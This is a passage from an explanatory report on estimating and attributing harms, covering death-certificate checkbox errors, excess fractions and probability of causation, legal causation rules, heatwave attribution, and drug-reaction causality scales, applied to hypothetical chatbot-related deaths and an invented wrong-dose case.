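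Joseph accepted that the method probably undercounts but told ProPublica that it was the best one available for judging the trend. It can show the trend reliably if it missed the same share of deaths in both periods. Rossen and colleagues had already given a reason to doubt that it did, because doctors who can tick a box may stop writing about the pregnancy in words. In a companion report, Hoyert, Uddin and Miniño (2020) recoded deaths from 2015 and 2016 without using the box and got a rate of 8.7. Rossen and colleagues used a model to estimate what the rates would have been if the box had never been introduced, and got 11.7 and 12.2 for those years. If doctors' habits explain the difference, Joseph's method misses a larger share of deaths in the later period and could hide a real increase.

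Other evidence suggests that each side is right about different years. *Trends in Maternal, Fetal, and Infant Mortality in the US, 2000-2023* attributes 66% of the rise between 2000 and 2019 to the checkbox, though with an interval of 14% to 117%. The same research also found a sharp increase in 2021 (University of Oxford, 2025). *Trends in Pregnancy-Related Mortality in the United States* (Njie, Hollier and colleagues, 2026) used a surveillance system in which specialists with obstetric training review the records of each death up to a year after pregnancy. The pregnancy-related death rate rose by about 20% a year from 2018 to 2021, largely because of infections such as COVID-19, and had returned to its pre-pandemic level by 2024.

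The long rise in maternal mortality up to 2017 was therefore mostly a change in measurement, while the increase during the pandemic was real. Robert Anderson, CDC's chief of mortality statistics, similarly said that the agency had gone from underestimating maternal deaths to overestimating them, but that he was fairly confident in the increases since 2018. The official rate for 2024 was 17.9 (Tsai, *NCHS Releases Final 2024 Maternal Mortality Data*).

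### Why rare causes attract false ticks

A checkbox can fail badly even if certifiers almost always fill it in correctly. Suppose that 100 of a million deaths involve some factor, and certifiers correctly tick the box for all 100. They also tick it by mistake for 0.5% of the other 999,900 deaths. That produces about 5,000 false ticks, so about 98% of the 5,100 ticks are false. In general, if a share $p$ of deaths involve the factor, certifiers tick a share $s$ of those and a share $f$ of the rest, then the proportion of ticks that are correct is

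$$\frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}$$

The 0.5% is one of three error rates that Rossen and colleagues assumed in their calculations. To find a plausible range, they looked at certificates for girls and women too young or too old to be pregnant. In the states with the most errors, between 0.05% and 0.34% of these certificates had the pregnancy box ticked. The table applies several rates to the invented million deaths.

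| Certificates ticked by mistake | False ticks | Share of all ticks that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 500 | 83% |
| 0.34% | 3,400 | 97% |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 98% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 99% |

A small increase in careless errors can also hide a real trend. Doubling the number of true cases would add only 100 ticks, while a rise in the error rate from 0.5% to 0.6% would add about 1,000.

The same arithmetic explains why the pregnancy box distorted the figures most for older women, who die more often and are rarely pregnant. Rossen and colleagues found that the box added 6 recorded maternal deaths per 100,000 births among women aged 30–34 and 145 among those aged 40 or over.

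### An "AI involved" box

It isn't clear whether any ICD code, coroner system or death registry yet records AI involvement in a standard way. In the United States, the National Violent Death Reporting System would be a natural place to do so. It collects details of suicides and homicides from sources that include coroners and police. CDC's *About these resources* lists version 6.1 of the system's coding manual, which defines every variable. If a question about AI were added, a trained person would answer it by applying written rules to a whole file, which did not happen with the pregnancy box on many death certificates.

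Limiting the question to suicides would also reduce the number of false ticks. In a country with 50,000 suicides a year, 100 of them involving AI, an error rate of 0.5% would produce about 250 false ticks instead of thousands, but 71% of the ticks would still be false. The error rate may be higher than 0.5%, because pregnancy is a matter of fact, while "involved" could mean anything from the person having a chatbot on their phone to receiving instructions from it.

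If states introduced the box one by one, the national total would rise for years whether or not the true number did. Journalists could easily mistake this for an epidemic, as they did with maternal deaths. If someone recorded when each state added the box, researchers could at least repeat Rossen and colleagues' comparison of each state before and after the change.

Before adopting the question, officials could test it by giving two coders the same files. For example, each coder might flag 100 of 1,000 deaths as involving AI, with 50 deaths flagged by both.

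| | Second coder flags | Second coder doesn't flag |
|---|---|---|
| **First coder flags** | 50 | 50 |
| **First coder doesn't flag** | 50 | 850 |

They agree on 900 deaths, or 90%, which sounds excellent. But if each had flagged 100 deaths at random, they would have agreed on about 820, with 10 flagged by both and 810 by neither. Cohen's kappa measures how far the coders got from chance agreement, $p_e$, towards perfect agreement, where $p_o$ is the agreement observed:

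$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

If each coder had flagged half the deaths, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8. When a factor is rare, most of the agreement comes from files that neither coder flagged. Here, at least one coder flagged 150 deaths, but both coders flagged only a third of those. The low kappa here would be a good reason to rewrite the question.

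The form would be more useful if it asked for facts and left the causal judgement for later. It could ask whether the person had used a chatbot in the month before death, with separate answers for "no" and "nobody checked". Without that distinction, a blank could be read as a "no", as happens with drugs in overdose deaths. Investigators would need to ask the same question about people who died in other ways. If 60% of young people who died by suicide had used a chatbot in their last month, that would be much less alarming if 60% of those killed in car crashes had done so too.

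## How many harms in a population would not have happened without the suspected cause?

To estimate how many deaths would not have happened without a suspected cause, epidemiologists usually compare the risk of death among people exposed to it with the risk among similar people who were not. Even a perfect record of who had used a chatbot before dying would not be enough to estimate how many of those people would have lived without it.

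### Relative risk and the excess fraction

The relative risk (RR) is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. Among the million chatbot users in the invented example, 154 died by suicide when a statistician expected 140, so the relative risk is

$$RR = \frac{154}{140} = 1.1$$

The excess fraction is the excess divided by the observed number of deaths, which depends only on the relative risk:

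$$\frac{154-140}{154} = 1-\frac{1}{RR} \approx 0.09$$

About 9% of the deaths are therefore excess. This fraction rises quickly with the relative risk and then levels off. It is 50% at a relative risk of 2, 90% at 10 and 99% at 100.

The probability of causation is the chance that a harm suffered by an exposed person would not have occurred without the exposure. It can differ from a fraction calculated from rates, because an exposure may bring some deaths forward and prevent others. The 9% figure is such a fraction, so it does not establish that there is a 9% chance that the chatbot caused a particular user's suicide. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* calls confusing the two quantities a common fallacy.

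### Deaths that would have happened later

*Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) distinguishes excess cases from "etiologic" ones. An excess case would not have occurred by the end of the study without the exposure. In an etiologic case, the exposure contributed to the disease, even if it only made the disease occur sooner.

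In a hypothetical example, a group of former soldiers was exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Over the next 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, when 18 would have done so anyway. Perhaps the radiation caused mutations in six men and did nothing to the rest, in which case it contributed to 25% of the cases. Or perhaps it made all 24 men develop leukaemia five years early. Without the radiation, the six who fell ill in the last five years would still have been healthy when the study ended. The excess is again six, but the radiation harmed all 24. A larger study wouldn't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same numbers.

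The same could be true of chatbots. Suppose a chatbot causes every user who was going to die by suicide to do so sooner, so that someone who would have died after 110 days dies after 100. If these deaths would have occurred at a steady rate of 140 a year, one year now includes 1.1 years' worth of deaths, or 154. The excess is still 14, but the chatbot hastened all 154 deaths.

Courts generally count an exposure as a cause if the harm would otherwise have happened later, according to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*. But counting hastened deaths this way ignores how much sooner they happened. Greenland and Robins describe a soldier killed by a machine gun ten seconds before a shell explodes in his trench. The bullet counts as the cause whether he would otherwise have died ten seconds later or lived another 70 years.

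The excess fraction fails in the opposite way if the study lasts long enough. Before modern life support, rabies killed everyone who developed its symptoms, but all of them would have died within 120 years anyway, so there are no excess deaths over that period. When timing matters, Greenland and Robins suggest estimating the years of life lost. Fourteen excess suicides among people who would otherwise have lived to 80 are a much greater loss than 14 among people who would have died the following year.

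### Deaths caused and deaths prevented

If a death counts as caused only when the user would otherwise have survived the year, hastened deaths are not counted. The excess is still a net figure, though, and all the rows in this table are consistent with the invented example.

| Deaths caused | Deaths prevented | Excess | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 14 | 9% |
| 34 | 20 | 14 | 22% |
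| 100 | 86 | 14 | 65% |
| 154 | 140 | 14 | 100% |

In the last row, the chatbot prevented all 140 deaths that would have happened without it and caused 154 others. That is far-fetched, but we can't rule it out from the totals alone.

Tian and Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000), worked out exactly how much the totals can reveal. They call this probability the probability of necessity, or PN. If $p_1$ is the risk with the exposure and $p_0$ the risk without it, and the exposure doesn't lower the overall risk, then

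$$1-\frac{1}{RR} \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \min\left(1,\ \frac{1-p_0}{p_1}\right)$$

In the example, PN could be anywhere from 9% to 100%. The upper limit falls below 100% only for very common harms. If 80% of exposed people and 70% of unexposed people suffered a harm, only 30% of people would escape it without the exposure. The exposure could have caused at most 30 of every 80 cases among exposed people, or 37.5%. Tian and Pearl's limits are sharp, meaning nobody can narrow them without more data or stronger assumptions.

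These limits assume no confounding, meaning that exposed and unexposed people would have had the same risk if nobody had been exposed. If the right baseline is 150 deaths because chatbot users are lonelier, the lower limit drops from 9% to under 3%. The limits also do not account for chance.

The probability is exactly 9% if the chatbot never prevents a death. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity, and epidemiologists often call it "no prevention". It is reasonable for asbestos, but a chatbot could plausibly persuade one user to call a helpline and worsen another's despair. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) also warns that the assumption may not hold in practice.

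*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives narrower limits by using other measured facts about the people in a study. Suppose half of the million users live alone, and they have 100 suicides against 70 expected, while the other half have 54 against 70 expected. The overall excess is still 14. But if the baseline is right for each group, the chatbot caused at least 30 deaths among those who live alone and prevented at least 16 among the rest, so the lower limit for PN rises from 9% to 19%. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows the limits by using partial knowledge of how the causes are connected.

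Combining an experiment with ordinary records can be even more informative. In Tian and Pearl's invented lawsuit, Mr. A died after choosing to take a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients who took the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who didn't. The excess fraction is only 12.5%, which seems to favour the manufacturer.

Outside the trial, half of the patients chose the drug. Two of every 1,000 who took it died, as did 28 of every 1,000 who didn't. According to the trial, 28 of every 2,000 patients would die if nobody took the drug. The 1,000 who didn't take it account for all 28 of those deaths, so everyone who took it would have survived without it, and the drug killed Mr. A. The raw death rates made the drug look safe because terminally ill patients had avoided it.

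Researchers are unlikely to run such a trial for chatbots and suicide. At the rates in the invented example, they would need about 12 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Why courts look for a doubling of risk

In a US civil case, a plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. A relative risk of 2 gives an excess fraction of exactly 50%, so some judges came to require evidence that an exposure more than doubled the risk.

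The best-known example is the 1995 *Daubert* ruling (*43 F.3d 1311*) on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. A US appeals court noted that about one baby in a thousand has a limb reduction defect anyway, so it required evidence of more than two per thousand among babies whose mothers took the drug. The families' experts offered none, and the families lost. The court added that a relative risk below 2 "actually tends to disprove legal causation".

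The court's conclusion goes too far. Tian and Pearl show that if there is no confounding, a relative risk above 2 guarantees a probability of causation above 50%. But a relative risk of 1.5 guarantees only that the probability is at least 33%, and it could be much higher. The court's conclusion would follow if the drug never prevented a defect, but the court didn't establish that.

The judges accepted that the rule would sometimes be unjust, because they thought some unfairness was inevitable when courts have to rely on probabilities. Suppose a drug prevents no injuries, and 100 would have occurred without it. If there are 190 injuries, the drug caused 90 of them, but none of the injured people can win on the statistics alone. If there are 210, all of them can win, including the 100 whose injuries the drug didn't cause.

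It also allowed plaintiffs to combine a relative risk below 2 with other evidence. In its example, smoking raises the risk of a birth defect by a factor of 1.5 on average, and drinking is another cause. A woman who smokes but doesn't drink could compare smokers with non-smokers among women who don't drink, and might find that smoking more than doubles their risk.

Hastened deaths are a more serious problem for the doubling rule. Greenland and Robins imagine an exposure that halves the time each exposed person has left to live. If people would otherwise die at a constant rate, the death rate exactly doubles. A court that required more than a doubling would reject every claim, even though the exposure had shortened every exposed person's life.

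The legal blog Tortini disputes this kind of objection in *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015), arguing that researchers can calculate relative risks for separate periods after exposure. This would help if an exposure brought many deaths forward into one period, but not in the example of halved lives, because the ratio of death rates there is 2 in every period.

Judges have disagreed about the rule. Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation* lists a 1999 ruling on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in which an appeals court rejected a trial court's "doubling dose" analysis. In an English bladder cancer case summarised by Guildhall Chambers, the court reasoned that if chemicals at work more than doubled the risk due to smoking, they were probably the cause "as a matter of logic".

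But the UK Supreme Court declined to require a doubling of risk for mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. According to UKSC Blog, an employer's asbestos had increased Enid Costello's risk by only 18%, which corresponds to an excess fraction of 15%. The trial judge found that this wasn't enough to make the employer the probable cause. The claim eventually succeeded under a special rule, explained in *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Ltd; Knowsley Metropolitan Borough Council v Willmore*, that makes employers liable for materially increasing the risk of mesothelioma. The rule settles who should pay when science can't identify the source of the fatal fibres, without showing that the employer probably caused the death.

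### Heatwaves in a cooler world

Climate scientists use the same arithmetic for extreme weather. If $P_1$ is the yearly probability of a heatwave in today's climate and $P_0$ is its probability without human-caused warming, the fraction of attributable risk is

$$FAR = 1-\frac{P_0}{P_1}$$

This is the excess fraction with $P_1/P_0$ as the relative risk. Scientists have no second Earth to use as a comparison group, so they simulate one.

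Barnes, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Climate change increases heat-health risks from 2026's May and June heatwaves*, studied two record-breaking heatwaves in England and Wales. They took one set of climate simulations that included human influences such as greenhouse gases and another that included only natural influences. They then fitted a statistical distribution for extremes to each set. Three days as hot as those in June would occur about once in 25.6 years with human influence and once in 146.8 years without it:

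$$FAR = 1-\frac{1/146.8}{1/25.6} \approx 0.83$$

To estimate deaths, the team instead used curves, based on deaths from 2000 to 2019, that relate temperature to the risk of dying in each small area. Applying these curves to the observed temperatures gave 553 heat-related deaths in May and 2,183 in June. The team then subtracted the warming due to human activity, which ranged from 1.2 to 1.7°C across counties, and applied the same curves to the cooler temperatures. This gave 327 fewer deaths in May and 825 fewer in June, or 59% and 38% of the totals. The 95% interval for June's share was 22% to 53%.

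June's 83% concerns the chance of a heatwave at least as hot as this one, while the 38% is the share of deaths that would not have happened if the same heatwave had been 1.5°C cooler. It would be wrong to multiply June's 2,183 deaths by 0.83, because the cooler heatwave would still have killed many people. The result would be about 1,800 deaths from climate change, more than twice the study's estimate.

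Greenland and Robins's question about timing also applies to these deaths. More than half of the estimated deaths were among people aged 85 or over, and a life shortened by a month adds as much to the total as one shortened by 20 years.

### Can anyone check a modelled death toll?

Some critics rejected the estimate of 2,700 heat deaths because it came from a model. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), an explainer on counting heat deaths, quotes a blog post in which Oxford academics wrote "Modelling tells us nothing". They argued that provisional figures for deaths from all causes didn't show those heat deaths. The researchers who made the estimate replied that their method had matched official analyses of earlier heatwaves.

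At the end of July, the UK's health security agency published an interim estimate of 2,877 deaths, based on excess deaths instead of the temperature curves. Antonio Gasparrini, one of the modellers, called the two results "spectacularly close". The estimates for May differed more. The agency estimated 753 deaths in England alone, while the model's earlier estimate was 553 for England and Wales together.

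The agency's figures are a good check on the number of heat deaths, but not on the share due to climate change, because death registers can't show how many people would have died if the climate had not warmed. Researchers can only test whether their estimate of that share changes when they use different data and models.

Barnes and colleagues compared four temperature datasets to see how much more likely a one-in-100-year heatwave had become since 1976. The best estimates ranged from 21 to 248 times more likely. The corresponding fractions of attributable risk are 95% and 99.6%, which are close because the fraction changes little once the ratio is high. The estimated increase in temperature varied much less than the ratio, from 2.2 to 3.1°C. This favours estimating deaths from the change in temperature, as the team did.

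The models can also share errors. Barnes and colleagues note that many underestimate warming in Europe, so the team considers its estimate conservative. But the curves may predict too many deaths if people have adapted to heat since 2000–2019.

The fraction of attributable risk also depends on how the event is defined. Human influence made heat like June's 5.7 times more likely if heat at any time of year counts (a fraction of 83%), but 15.7 times more likely if only June counts (94%). The two definitions differ more for May, because similar heat now occurs about every two years at some point in the year but perhaps once in 580 years in May itself. As with a baseline, choosing the definition after seeing the results could make warming look more or less important.

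Barnes and colleagues published both versions and used a standard one-in-100-year event to study trends. The temperature change was again less sensitive, at least for June. The simulations gave 1.5°C for June alone and 1.7°C for the whole year, compared with 1.0°C and 1.5°C for May. The death estimates don't need a threshold for how rare the heat was, but the researchers still had to choose the dates and area.

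The share of deaths attributed to human influence on the climate in one heatwave may not apply to another. Earlier studies described by Carbon Brief attributed 506 of 735 deaths (69%) in Paris in the summer of 2003 to this influence, but only 64 of 315 (20%) in London. For a 2021 heatwave in British Columbia, the share was 11–15%.

### What did AI replace?

Physicists understand greenhouse warming well enough to simulate a cooler planet. Simulating a society without chatbots would be much harder, partly because it isn't obvious what people would do instead. Even climate scientists have to choose which cooler climate to compare with. Barnes and colleagues compared 2026 with a world 1.4°C cooler, to represent no human-caused warming, and also with the climate of 1976, which was 1.1°C cooler.

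For chatbots, the choice could change whether the excess is positive or negative. The expected deaths in this table are invented, and the observed number is always 154.

| What the million users would have done instead | Expected deaths | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Talked to nobody about their problems | 160 | −6 |
| What similar people without chatbots do | 140 | 14 |
| Talked to trained helpline staff | 120 | 34 |

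The helpline comparison would be useful to a government deciding whether to pay for more helpline staff. It would be misleading in a debate about banning chatbots if most users would never have called a helpline. If a single company withdrew its chatbot, its users might switch to a competitor's equally dangerous one. The withdrawal would then save nobody, even if withdrawing every chatbot would save 14 people. A company choosing between two versions of its own chatbot should compare them with each other.

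### Gross harm and net harm

Gross harm counts the harms caused, while net harm subtracts the harms prevented. If a chatbot caused 100 deaths and prevented 86, gross harm is 100 deaths and net harm is 14. A ban would save 100 people and lose 86, so net harm is the better guide to whether to ban the chatbot. Gross harm matters more to an engineer, because a redesign might prevent many of the 100 deaths while still saving the other 86 people. It is also closer to what a bereaved family wants to know, because the lives saved don't change whether the chatbot caused their son's death.

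An excess measures only net harm. A net harm of zero could mean that a chatbot affects nobody, or that it kills 50 teenagers a year and saves 50 adults. Making the comparison separately for different groups can set a minimum for gross harm, as it did for users who live alone, and can also show who bears the harm.

### Harms with more than one cause

Because one harm can have several but-for causes, the excess fractions for different causes can add up to more than 100%. Greenland and Robins give the example of people who develop lung cancer only because they smoked and also worked with asbestos. Each of these cases counts fully towards both exposures.

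Philosophers call a harm overdetermined when either of two causes would have been enough to produce it. Removing only one cause changes nothing, so the but-for test finds that neither caused the harm, even though removing both would have prevented it.

Suppose swindlers commit 100 frauds, each using both a cloned voice and leaked personal data. In 60 of them the swindlers needed both, and in the other 40 either one alone would have been enough.

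| What is removed | Frauds prevented |
|---|---|
| Voice cloning only | 60 |
| Leaked data only | 60 |
| Both | 100 |

Adding the two separate figures gives 120 frauds, more than the 100 that happened. If either tool alone had been enough in all 100 cases, both separate figures would have been zero. Someone counting AI frauds should therefore state which causes they imagine removing, and avoid adding up estimates made by removing one cause at a time.

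Courts sometimes divide responsibility into shares instead. In an earlier mesothelioma case described by the UK Supreme Court, judges made each employer pay in proportion to how much its asbestos had added to the risk. Parliament intervened in 2006. Such shares add up to 100% because judges design them that way. Similarly, Greenland and Robins say that when asbestos and smoking together harm people, deciding how much each party should pay is a legal problem, not a scientific one. If a court held the maker of a voice-cloning tool 40% responsible for those 100 frauds, that wouldn't mean 40 of them would have failed without the tool.

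## Can a single harm be attributed to an AI system?

An excess of 14 suicides among a million chatbot users doesn't show which of the people who died would otherwise have lived, but a family, a coroner or a court needs an answer about one person. WHO's *Causality assessment of an adverse event following immunization (AEFI)* (2019), a manual for committees that review illnesses after vaccination, distinguishes whether a vaccine can cause an illness ("Can it?") from whether it did so in a particular patient ("Did it?"). WHO warns that reviewers can rarely give a straightforward answer about one patient. They can still grade how well the evidence fits a causal link, and drug safety specialists have been writing rules for this since the 1970s.

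### Scoring a drug reaction

The Naranjo scale, which researchers in Toronto published in 1981, has ten questions about a patient who fell ill after taking a drug. LiverTox, a US government reference work on drugs and liver injury, lists the score for each answer, and "don't know" always scores zero.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Have earlier reports established that the drug can cause this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
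| Did the reaction begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| Did the patient improve after stopping the drug or taking an antidote? | +1 | 0 |
| Did the reaction return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| Could something else have caused the reaction on its own? | −1 | +2 |
| Did the reaction return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
| Did tests find toxic levels of the drug in the blood or other fluids? | +1 | 0 |
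| Was the reaction worse at a higher dose, or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 |
| Had the patient reacted similarly to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 |
| Does objective evidence confirm the reaction? | +1 | 0 |

A total of 9 or more makes the drug's role "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

Much of this amounts to a small experiment on one patient. If a rash fades when she stops the drug and comes back when she restarts it, her doctor has seen her both with and without the suspected cause. The but-for test concerns that comparison, which nobody can make after a death.

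The scale is also partly circular. Two detailed published reports are enough for a "yes" to the first question, so they add a point to every later case. According to LiverTox, an assessor may also answer "yes" to the question about taking the drug again, even if the patient never did, when the link is well known and a second exposure would be unsafe. A drug's reputation can therefore contribute three points. The case gets two more if the illness came after the drug, which brings the total to 5, or "probable", even if the answer to every other question is "don't know". Anyone who then cites such cases as evidence against the drug is partly relying on its reputation.

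"Don't know" is a common answer to questions on the Naranjo scale. *Utilization of the Naranjo scale to evaluate adverse drug reactions* (Murali, Suppes and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 1,676 reactions at a children's hospital and found that the answers to four of the ten questions were unknown more than 85% of the time.

In the WHO-UMC system, named after the WHO and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, assessors read the whole file and choose a category rather than adding up points. The criteria below follow *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* (Manjhi, Singh and Kumar, 2024).

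| Category | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing, no other explanation, a plausible response to stopping the drug, a specific and recognised reaction, and a return on re-exposure if necessary |
| Probable | Reasonable timing, other explanations unlikely, and a reasonable response to stopping the drug |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but disease or other drugs could also explain the event |
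| Unlikely | Improbable timing, and other plausible explanations |
| Conditional | Assessors need more data or are still examining them |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can supplement it |

"Possible" is such a low standard that any suicide in the week after using a chatbot could meet it. The Uppsala centre doesn't rely on these grades alone when it looks for new side effects. UMC's *Clinical assessment* explains that it usually needs more than one report and judges a series of cases by the Bradford Hill criteria, a list of considerations epidemiologists use to decide whether an association is causal.

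### Events after vaccination

WHO's procedure for vaccines has four steps:

1. **Eligibility:** reviewers check that the investigation is complete, identify the vaccine and settle on a valid diagnosis.
2. **Checklist:** they look for other causes, a known link to the vaccine, a plausible delay and published evidence against a link. They also consider whether the event could have happened without vaccination, given its background rate.
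3. **Algorithm:** they take their answers through a flowchart.
4. **Classification:** they call the event consistent with a causal link, indeterminate, or inconsistent (coincidental). If key facts are missing, they call it unclassifiable.

A "consistent" event may be due to the vaccine itself, a defective batch, a mistake in giving the injection, or anxiety about being injected. Investigators of AI harms could usefully draw the same distinctions, since a faulty update and a hospital's misuse of a working system need different remedies.

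Good physical evidence can settle a case either way. When a British teenager died after being vaccinated against human papillomavirus, people first blamed the vaccine, but a post-mortem found a malignant tumour in her chest. In Japan, doctors suspected a mumps vaccine in at least 311 cases of meningitis, and laboratories found the vaccine virus in the spinal fluid of 96 of those patients. WHO treats such a finding as definitive proof.

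Most cases have no such evidence, so reviewers rely on what they know about the population. If nobody has established whether a vaccine can cause an illness, WHO expects many individual cases to be classed as "indeterminate". A critique, *Revised World Health Organization (WHO)’s causality assessment of adverse events following immunization*, objects that the scheme is so biased that "literally no" events are classed that way. If so, committees would rarely flag a previously undocumented side effect.

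Another objection is that a harm can have several causes. The glossary in WHO's manual defines a causal association as one with "no other factors intervening", although the manual says elsewhere that several factors can act together. The opinion article *Causality assessment of adverse events following immunization* argues that finding another cause shouldn't rule out the vaccine if the two may have interacted. This seems right, and it applies more strongly to suicide, where finding that the person had severe depression wouldn't show that a chatbot made no difference.

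### How often assessors agree

Naranjo's team reported kappas above 0.6 for its own scale, but others have struggled to match that. LiverTox cites a Spanish study in which two reviewers graded 225 suspected liver injuries and agreed on only 45%. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) compared WHO-UMC with the Liverpool tool, a flowchart adapted from Naranjo's questions. *Imputation of adverse drug reactions* (Varallo, Planeta and colleagues, 2017) tested ten methods in a Brazilian hospital. The Liverpool tool's developers tested it on published case reports in *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*.

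| Study | Cases | Assessors | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish study in LiverTox | 225 | 2 | Naranjo 0.17, a scale designed for liver injury 0.71 |
| Mouton and colleagues | 48 | 4 | WHO-UMC 0.61, Liverpool 0.27 |
| Varallo and colleagues | 44 | 4 | WHO-UMC 0.36, Naranjo 0.20 |
| *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment* | 37 | 7 | Liverpool 0.43 |

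These studies are small, and three of the four Brazilian assessors were pharmacy students. Still, explicit questions didn't reliably beat an expert's overall impression. Mouton and colleagues suggest that a flowchart can make assessors skip useful information. About half of their assessments with the Liverpool tool never reached the question about taking the drug again.

Their assessors disagreed most about the probability that an underlying disease was to blame. The odds of rating that probability low were about five times as high for clinicians as for pharmacists. Naranjo's team also saw the most disagreement over alternative causes. Assessors can usually agree on dates and test results, but they have to judge what would have happened without the drug, and that judgement matters most for the but-for test. Mouton and colleagues describe a grade as an expression of "the rater's uncertainty",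 not a property of the reaction. WHO reports "realistic agreement" between assessors in India and Zimbabwe for its vaccine procedure, but that description is hard to compare with a kappa.

### Reconstructing a state of mind

After a suicide, investigators can't remove the suspected cause and see whether the person improves. They can instead carry out a psychological autopsy, a method that researchers in Los Angeles developed in the 1950s to help the coroner classify unclear deaths. They interview relatives, friends and doctors, read medical and police records, and piece together the person's last months. The method is better at showing whether someone intended to die than which of several troubles caused the death.

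Everyone involved knows that the person died, so a cancelled dinner can look like a warning sign in hindsight. Grieving parents may look for an explanation that makes sense of the death or eases their guilt. Some will blame a person or product, and others will hide a family quarrel.

Suppose researchers study 100 people who died by suicide and 100 who died in accidents, and 30 in each group had a serious argument in their last week. Relatives of those who died by suicide have gone over that week many times and recall 27 of the arguments. Relatives of the accident victims recall 18. Arguments then appear 50% more common before suicides, even though they were equally common in both groups.

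A chat log doesn't depend on memory, because the computer records it during the conversation. But a reader who knows that the user died will still pick out the dark messages from thousands of ordinary ones. Researchers could reduce this bias by mixing in logs from living users and asking readers to judge all the logs without knowing which users died.

### What courts decide

Tort law, which covers claims for injuries outside contracts, has its own tests, though they vary between countries and US states. A claimant usually has to show that the but-for test is more likely than not met. The test normally compares what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had taken proper care, not if the defendant hadn't existed.

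Some courts instead ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. This helps with overdetermined harms, which the but-for test misses. If two careless people start fires that merge and burn down a house, a court can find that each fire was a substantial factor, even though either alone would have burned the house down. But "substantial" has no fixed threshold, so two juries could reasonably disagree.

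Courts also limit liability to foreseeable kinds of harm. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a man to double his medicine, and he is injured when his taxi crashes on the way to buy more. He would not have been in the taxi without the advice, so a statistician comparing users with non-users would count his injury in the excess harm among users. But a court would probably not hold the chatbot's maker liable, because a car crash isn't the kind of harm that makes wrong doses dangerous.

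A verdict decides whether one party should answer for one injury, based on the evidence the parties brought. The judges in the lawsuits over chatbots will face that question, but adding up their verdicts wouldn't give the number of deaths that chatbots caused. People with weak evidence may never sue, and many who do sue will settle before a verdict.

### A wrong dose, without the log and with it

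In an invented case, Mrs Reed starts taking methotrexate for arthritis. Arthritis patients normally take it once a week, and taking it daily can be fatal. She takes it every day for eight days and goes into hospital with bone marrow failure. She recovers after stopping the drug and receiving an antidote, and her doctors rule out other illnesses.

The drug's role is easy to grade on the Naranjo scale. The known reaction scores 1, the timing 2, her recovery 1, the lack of other causes 2 and the blood tests 1, for a total of 7, or "probable". An assessor who uses the exception for well-known links adds 2, which raises the total to 9, or "definite".

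But this doesn't explain why she took the drug daily. Mrs Reed remembers asking a medical chatbot about it, and her daughter is sure that it told her to take a tablet every morning. Her browser history shows a visit to the chatbot on the day she started. The label on the box reads "once a week" in small print, and she takes a similar-looking blood pressure tablet daily. If we apply the WHO-UMC criteria with the chatbot's answer as the drug and her daily use as the reaction, the grade is "possible", because the timing fits but she could have confused the two tablets.

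The company then releases the log. At 8:12 that morning she typed the drug's name and asked how often to take it, and the chatbot replied "once a day". She asked whether morning or evening was better, and took her first tablet ten minutes later. Confusion with the other tablet now looks unlikely, so the grade rises to "probable". It doesn't reach "certain", because she might have misread the box anyway. If the chatbot had answered "once a week", the grade would have fallen to "unlikely".

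Some invented figures show how useful the log is as evidence. Suppose 100,000 patients ask the chatbot about this drug, and it gives 1% of them the wrong answer. One in five of those patients follows it. Among everyone else, one in 500 takes the drug daily by mistake, as they would have done without a chatbot.

| Chatbot's answer | Patients | Take the drug daily | Would have done so anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
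| "Once a day" | 1,000 | 200 | 2 |
| "Once a week" | 99,000 | 198 | 198 |

Without a log, all anyone knows is that Mrs Reed is one of the 398 patients who asked about the drug and took it daily. The chatbot caused 198 of those mistakes, if its wrong answer never prevents one:

$$\frac{198}{398} \approx 50\% \qquad\qquad \frac{198}{200} = 99\%$$

The first figure is actually 49.7%, so on these figures she would narrowly lose in court without the log. The second applies once the log shows that she received the wrong answer, and she would then win easily. In reality nobody would know the rates this precisely, but a record of what the chatbot replied would still usually be far more informative than a record showing only that she used it.

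### The records an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* lists the information that could help explain a failure by an AI agent, a system that acts through tools such as a web browser. Most of it would be just as useful for investigating Mrs Reed's chatbot.

| Record | What it could help to establish about the wrong dose |
|---|---|
| Prompts, replies and timestamps | What she asked, what the chatbot answered, and whether this came before the first tablet |
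| Web pages and other material given to the model | Whether the error came from a bad source |
| Reasoning trace, the working text a model produces before its answer | Whether the model mixed up two drugs |
| Tool records | Whether a search of a drug database failed |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and change logs | Whether a recent update introduced the error |
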